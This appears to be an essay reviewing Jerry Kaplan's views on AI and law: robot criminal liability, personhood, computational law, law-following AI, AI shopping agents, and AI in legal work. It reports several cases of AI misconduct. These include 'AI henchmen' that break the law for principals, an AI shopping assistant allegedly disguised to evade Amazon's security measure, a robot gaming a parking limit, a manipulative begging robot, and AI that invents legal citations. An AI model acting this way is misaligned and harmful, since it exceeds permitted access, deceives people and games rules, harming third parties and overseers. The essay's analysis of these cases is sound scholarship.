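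It doesn't follow that a crime can happen without a human mind. American courts usually convict corporations through *respondeat superior*, Latin for "let the master answer". Under this doctrine, as Abbott and Sarch explain, the law attributes an employee's guilty state of mind to the company, which has no mind of its own, if the employee was acting within the scope of the job and in the company's interest. In the coffee-robot case, there is no guilty state of mind to attribute to the robot, because the owner wanted a drink and the engineers wanted a polite robot. If someone had intended the assault, prosecutors could charge that person and would have little need to charge the robot.

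Abbott and Sarch offer a better argument for Kaplan's position than he does. On a common theory, criminal guilt means showing too little regard for interests that the law protects, and it depends mostly on how the defendant behaves. Suppose a company learns through its staff that its waste is seeping into a town's drinking water, and it carries on as before. Its procedures gave that information too little weight, so the company itself seems guilty. A machine built to consider people's interests and legal rules could also give them too little weight. A court could even find something like intention by asking whether the machine was adjusting its behavior to make a result more likely.

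On this test the coffee robot intended to hold the husband down, since it would presumably have tightened its grip if he had started to slip free. But it hardly showed too little regard for others, because it was trying to stop what it mistook for a robbery. A person who made the same mistake on reasonable grounds would often have a defense. So even a legal system willing to convict machines might acquit this one.

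The theory also helps with the tension between Kaplan's "moral agent" and his view that there is no one inside these machines. If guilt depends on behavior, a machine without a mind can meet the definition, and Kaplan can hold both views. However, Abbott and Sarch specify that they mean legal guilt and do not claim that machines are morally responsible. Kaplan would do better to drop the word "moral". He describes a system that can detect that an act is forbidden and choose another. That ability is a poor reason to blame the system, though it may be a good reason to regulate it.

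Abbott and Sarch make the case for punishing AI but then reject the idea, because it would require big changes to criminal law and might encourage people to treat machines as their equals. They also worry about "rights creep", in which a legal person that starts out with only duties gradually acquires rights, as they think American corporations have. They prefer wider civil liability and, if that isn't enough, a designated human or company that must answer for each system. For a commercial product, this would be the manufacturer or supplier by default. In the coffee case, the company that sold the robot would have to answer for it, so the judge would not need a precedent from the law of slavery.

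### The slave codes

The judge finds his precedent in the slave codes, the separate laws under which American colonies and states governed enslaved people. Kaplan writes that these codes treated slaves as property yet "inevitably" held them, not their owners, responsible for their crimes. In the Big Think video he says, more cautiously, that owners were liable "under certain conditions". He uses the codes to show that a legal system can punish property for its own acts, which would spare a robot's owner from prison.

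The cautious version is closer to the truth, because criminal punishment and compensation followed different rules. The precedent was supposed to relieve the owner, but Louisiana's Civil Code of 1825 made a master liable for damage that an enslaved person caused, in addition to whatever punishment that person suffered. The master could escape the debt by surrendering the person to the victim, who would recover the money through a sale. Kaplan's judge does something uncomfortably similar when he hands the robot over for a year.

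A deeper problem with the comparison is that the slave codes punished people, so they are no evidence that a thing without a mind can commit a crime. Kaplan says that enslaved people were conscious human beings with the same basic rights as anyone else, though he adds that not everybody thought so at the time. The codes could punish them, and frighten others by doing so, because enslaved people understood threats and felt pain. Lawmakers recognized their humanity when punishing them, even though they denied it when allowing them to be sold.

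Chesterman criticizes other writers who draw on slavery, including some who look to the *peculium*, a fund that a Roman slave could manage in business while remaining property. He says that relying on such long-discarded laws is not the strongest case for giving AI a legal status, and that comparing AI with oppressed humans risks trivializing the achievement of human rights. Kaplan doesn't need the comparison, because his example of dogs already shows that the law can limit an owner's liability for something that acts by itself without putting the dog on trial.

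### Personhood now or later

Recent writers on AI personhood disagree less about present systems than about future ones. Chesterman thinks most legal systems could make AI a legal person, but that none has to and all should refrain for now. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025), in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?*, also want chatbots and other existing systems to remain objects in law. Unlike Chesterman, they already favor personhood for some future systems with sufficiently human-like abilities.

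Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. The law creates *fictional* persons, such as corporations, because they are useful, and can abolish them when they aren't. *Non-fictional* persons, such as human beings, already exist, and the law only recognizes them. Alexander and colleagues insist that fictional personhood is not a step toward the non-fictional kind. Kaplan's expedient personhood is clearly fictional in this sense, so the point of his joke about marriage is also legally correct.

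For the most advanced future machines, Alexander and colleagues prefer non-fictional legal personhood, with protections such as due process and freedom from slavery. They worry that the law as a whole will stop making sense if it keeps treating human-like machines as objects, for instance when people try to marry their companion robots or leave them money. Their argument does not rest on a claim that the machines will be sentient. They cite slavery as a warning, because a status halfway between person and thing produced extreme incoherence and eventually a war.

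This is a weak reason for so large a step. People already love their dogs, and the law remains coherent without letting them marry one. Slavery was intolerable because its victims were persons, whatever the statutes said. Nobody can tell whether a future machine will resemble them without asking whether it is sentient, a question these authors set aside. Chesterman addresses that question and would reconsider if a machine demonstrably experienced the world and could account for why it acted, but he sees no evidence of that so far.

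Some American states have already passed laws denying legal personhood to AI systems. Alexander and colleagues cite Utah's H.B. 249 of 2024 as a recent example, and Idaho passed a similar ban in 2022. These laws would stop a court from treating a chatbot as a person, but they probably would not prevent Bayern's LLC arrangement, in which the company is the legal person and the program only makes its decisions.

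In September 2025 police in San Bruno, California, stopped a driverless Waymo taxi for an illegal U-turn but had no driver to ticket. Under AB 1777, a California law that took effect in July 2026, an officer can instead issue a notice of noncompliance to the manufacturer, which must report it to the Department of Motor Vehicles. The department can also do to a fleet roughly what Kaplan wanted the bar to do to a robot lawyer. In October 2023 it suspended Cruise's driverless permits after one of the company's cars dragged a pedestrian in San Francisco. The suspension took every Cruise robotaxi in the state off the road, not just the car involved.

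## Can the law be written into the machine?

California suspended Cruise's robotaxis only after one of them dragged a pedestrian. Machines that follow the rules in the first place would be better, and in his sixth question of 2024, Kaplan asks why people can't just program them that way. CodeX, the Stanford center where he was a fellow, has worked on a version of this problem for more than two decades.

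The field is called computational law. CodeX describes its aim as "to express legal rules in computational form", so that a computer can apply them to the facts of a case. A legal search engine finds the right statute for a lawyer to read, whereas these systems, as Stanford Law School puts it, "provide answers, not just documents". Michael Genesereth, a computer scientist who co-founded CodeX, gave tax software as the familiar example at the center's 2015 conference, which the legal news site Above the Law covered. He also presented Project Calc, an attempt to put building codes and accessibility rules into architects' design software so that it could warn them about, say, a doorway too narrow for a wheelchair.

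As far as the record shows, Kaplan's part in this was small. He gave the February 2015 talk on AI and the law and made a forecast about lawyers at that year's conference. Genesereth presented the center's projects.

In 1986 Marek Sergot, Robert Kowalski and colleagues at Imperial College London published an early landmark, *The British Nationality Act as a Logic Program*. Under the act, a person born in the United Kingdom after it took effect is a citizen if, at the time of the birth, either parent was a citizen or settled there. The program checks the place and date of birth and then looks for a qualifying parent, which may mean applying the act's rules to the parent too. Exceptions are harder to program. An abandoned newborn counts as a citizen "unless the contrary is shown", so the program must be able to withdraw its answer if evidence shows that neither parent qualified. Adults who apply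 for citizenship need "good character", which the act does not define, so a program must rely on a person to judge it.

### A parking rule in three conditions

An invented example shows how the method works and where it stops. A town has a two-hour parking limit and exempts residents. A car is in violation if all three of these conditions hold:

1. It is in the two-hour zone.
2. It has been there for more than 120 minutes.
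3. It has no valid resident's permit.

At 1 p.m. there are three cars in the zone:

| Car | Arrived | Minutes parked | Resident's permit | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Red | 11:30 | 90 | No | Legal |
| Blue | 10:00 | 180 | No | Violation |
| Green | 8:00 | 300 | Yes | Legal |

Anyone can check these results. But suppose the driver of the blue car went into a bakery at 10:00 and collapsed, and an ambulance took her to hospital. The result is still a violation. A programmer could add a fourth condition, that there is no medical emergency, but would have to define one, including whether a migraine counts and whether it counts if the driver was helping somebody else. The town council never decided these things, so the programmer would be making policy.

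Towns usually deal with this after the fact. The driver gets a ticket and writes to explain, and a clerk cancels it. That only works if the driver can break the rule. In 2015 Genesereth raised a related worry, which he called "The Cop In The Backseat". The technology to detect a driver speeding or driving drunk already existed, and designers could make the system a good cop that gives a warning or a bad cop with zero tolerance. A car that cannot exceed the limit is stricter than either, because a driver with a bleeding passenger can't choose to speed and argue about the fine later.

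The parking rule can also fail when a machine obeys it. A self-driving car could leave the zone after 119 minutes, circle the block and park again, all day. It would never break the rule, but shoppers would still have nowhere to park. The limit works on people because few of them will interrupt their work every two hours to move a car.

### Computational ethics

Kaplan saw misbehaving machines as an engineering problem. In his December 2016 Carnegie Council talk, he used the term "computational ethics" for building machines that do things that would normally require ethical judgment. He found the philosophers' theories interesting but thought the real problems were broader and more practical. He asked only that the machines behave in ways society finds acceptable.

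That makes the task sound modest, but Kaplan also called it the greatest challenge for AI over the next 10 to 20 years. This is hard to reconcile with how easily he dismissed HAL 9000 the same evening. Perhaps the difference is that "don't kill people", unlike most conventions, has hardly any exceptions in ordinary life.

His standard has the advantage that people can test a machine's behavior without settling whether it has a mind. In his 2024 book, Kaplan predicts a new industry of private and public organizations that will formally test whether systems behave acceptably. But "acceptable" is no easier to define than "emergency". The coffee-fetching robot had correctly observed that a crowd approved of holding down a thief, and following that convention led it to commit an assault.

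Conventions can also conflict with the law. On many highways most drivers go slightly over the speed limit, so a car that does the same follows convention but breaks the law. Kaplan's standard doesn't settle whether the designer should choose the convention or the law.

Some objectionable behavior by machines may be legal. Kaplan imagined a cute robot in Times Square that holds out a cup and begs for a dollar. He thought people would give it money all day, even though, in his words, "It's a vending machine." He objected to machines that fool people into acting against their own interests, but a designer who checked only for broken laws might approve this robot.

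### Teaching the law instead of coding it

In *Law Informs Code* (2022), John Nay, then a fellow at CodeX, proposed that AI systems learn from the law as a body of examples. Nobody can write a machine's goal, or a contract, that covers every situation. Courts have long filled such gaps in contracts with broad standards, such as reasonable care or an adviser's duty to put the client first. Nay wanted AI systems to learn how to apply these standards from statutes and cases. Like Kaplan, he did not want to wait for philosophers to agree, and he thought democratically made law was a more legitimate guide than an engineer's own ethics.

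A language model trained this way could probably see that the driver in hospital deserves leniency. It would also be easier to mislead. A driver whose meeting ran late has an incentive to call it an emergency, and that claim wouldn't change the result of the three-condition program. It seems sensible to use written rules to check the time and the permit, and to have a model or a clerk judge the excuse. Vanderbilt Law School's *With AI-Managed Corporations on the Horizon* describes a similar proposal, in which AI agents train on both the letter and the spirit of the law, language models monitor and reward them, and human courts remain available for edge cases.

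Kaplan writes in 2024 that GAIs will be "infinitely flexible and compliant". He means compliant with their users, some of whom will be criminals. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe et al. (2025) call the resulting danger "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their principals and will break the law for them, for example by committing cyber extortion. They also worry about government, because an official can refuse an unlawful order and an automated bureaucracy might not. They propose imposing legal duties on AI agents about as broad as those on humans, and requiring designers to build agents that rigorously obey those duties.

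This goes further than Kaplan, who assumes that competent engineers will build in good behavior. The difference matters most where breaking the law is profitable, because a customer may then want the very design that Kaplan calls a mistake.

Rigorous obedience still needs judgment, however, because the law includes excuses as well as prohibitions, and many offenses depend on what the offender intended or how much care they took. LawAI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) has separate sections on the standard of care for AI agents, evaluating their mental states and the risks of automated compliance, so supporters of the idea know that these problems are open.

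### What may an agent do for its owner?

Little law covers Kaplan's everyday cases, so building an agent to obey the law would not settle how it should act in them. One such case is standing in line. People already pay others to do it, and in 2015 the US Supreme Court banned paid line-standers from the queue for seats reserved for lawyers. A queue gives seats to those willing to spend their own time, and any substitute, human or robot, defeats that purpose. A robot makes the problem worse because it can wait at almost no cost to its owner. A driverless car that can circle for an hour until a parking space opens raises the same problem.

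Nine days after Kaplan predicted that people would demand laws if they could see robots jumping the line, President Obama signed a law covering concert tickets, the Better Online Ticket Sales Act, or BOTS Act. The act bans getting around the controls that a ticket seller uses to enforce its posted purchase limits or to keep sales in order, and it restricts the resale of tickets obtained that way. Despite its name, it does not ban buying tickets with software, so a program that buys two tickets within the seller's rules is legal. Enforcement has been slow, and the Federal Trade Commission did not bring its first cases until January 2021, against three New York ticket brokers.

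Perplexity, an AI company, makes a browser called Comet, which includes an assistant that logs into a customer's Amazon account and shops on instruction. Amazon (2025) sent Perplexity a cease-and-desist letter in October, complaining that it had disguised the assistant as an ordinary Chrome browser and had got around a new security measure within 24 hours. Amazon sued in November under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the federal anti-hacking law, and its California counterpart.

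Kaplan predicts assistants that book vacations, "all with your permission, of course". The dispute over Perplexity's shopping bots on Amazon was about whether the customer's permission is enough. On March 9, 2026, a district court held that it probably wasn't and granted an injunction against Perplexity, according to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent ‘Access’ to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026). The Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals put the injunction on hold eight days later, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). It threw the injunction out on August 4.

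The appeals court reasoned that the assistant is "a tool, not a person", so the customer, not Perplexity, had accessed Amazon's computers. McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the judges limited this reasoning to the two anti-hacking laws and left open whether Perplexity could be liable in tort for the assistant's actions. The judges also worried that Amazon's theory could expose ordinary users to criminal liability.

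If the customer is the one acting, as this reasoning implies, the customer may also be the one who breaks Amazon's terms of service. The court said in a footnote that Amazon could still regulate access through those terms. In comments on McCarthy's post, the law professor Eric Goldman recalls a 2007 case in which Ticketmaster won against RMG, a company that supplied ticket-buying software. As Goldman understands the murky facts, RMG's customers operated the software with some continuing help from RMG. A software maker that helps its customers too much may therefore become responsible itself, though nobody knows where the limit is.

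Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, but on September 10 the court left the ruling in place (MediaPost, *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity*, 2026). Amazon then changed its approach, filing an amended complaint on September 21 that relies on contract law and accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*, 2026). It had also begun to block Muse, Meta's new assistant, with a popup telling customers that an unauthorized agent violates terms they had agreed to. Amazon compares such assistants to food delivery apps, which in its view should respect a restaurant's decision not to take part.

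The BOTS Act instead tests whether someone got around a seller's controls, so Amazon's claim about the 24-hour workaround would be central if it applied. But Congress limited the act to event tickets, where one buyer's software leaves other fans without seats. A customer whose assistant orders detergent usually takes nothing from anyone else, so it is harder to justify giving the store the same protection.

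### Will computers do the lawyers' work?

At the 2015 CodeX conference, Kaplan told an Above the Law columnist that he firmly believed computers would make 80 to 90 percent of legal work redundant. He gave no exact time frame, so the forecast can't yet be proved wrong. His own center, Stanford Law School's CodeX, was more cautious. Its post *What is Computational Law?* (2021) said the technology would not eliminate the need for human legal professionals.

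The US legal services industry employed about 1.2 million people in 2025, near its record, so nothing close to 80 percent of legal jobs had disappeared. This is weaker evidence against Kaplan than it looks, because he was talking about work rather than jobs. If software drafts most of a contract, the firm may keep the lawyer to check it, or clients may order more contracts because they cost less. The checking is still necessary. By the end of 2025, the researcher Damien Charlotin had collected hundreds of court cases in which someone filed material that AI had invented, often citations to nonexistent decisions.

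There are signs of the change Kaplan expected. Stanford Law School's *Stanford's FutureLaw Explores What Comes Next as AI Reshapes the Law* (2026) describes a panel at CodeX's April 2026 conference on whether traditional law firms can compete with new ones built around AI. Nay, who now runs a company called Norm Ai, also spoke at the conference. A debate about business models doesn't show how much legal work has moved to machines, but few law firms built around AI existed in 2015.

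In a more specific forecast from 2024, Kaplan predicts that people will be able to "hire" a GAI for a legal dispute, and that it may plead before an electronic arbitrator that decides immediately, at a fraction of the cost of the current system. Using AI as the lawyer has gone badly so far. In 2023 the company DoNotPay dropped a plan to have a chatbot coach a defendant in traffic court through an earpiece, after warnings from state bar officials. In February 2025 the Federal Trade Commission finalized an order that required the company to pay $193,000 and to stop claiming, without evidence, that its service was equal to a human lawyer. Kaplan's idea of a robot that must pass the bar and can be disbarred would at least give such a product a legal route into court.

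Kaplan's idea of an AI arbitrator has come further. In November 2025 the American Arbitration Association introduced one for construction disputes that the parties argue entirely in writing. Both sides have to opt in, and Kaplan predicted that people would want to. They don't get the immediate decision he described, because a human arbitrator reviews the AI's draft before it becomes an award.
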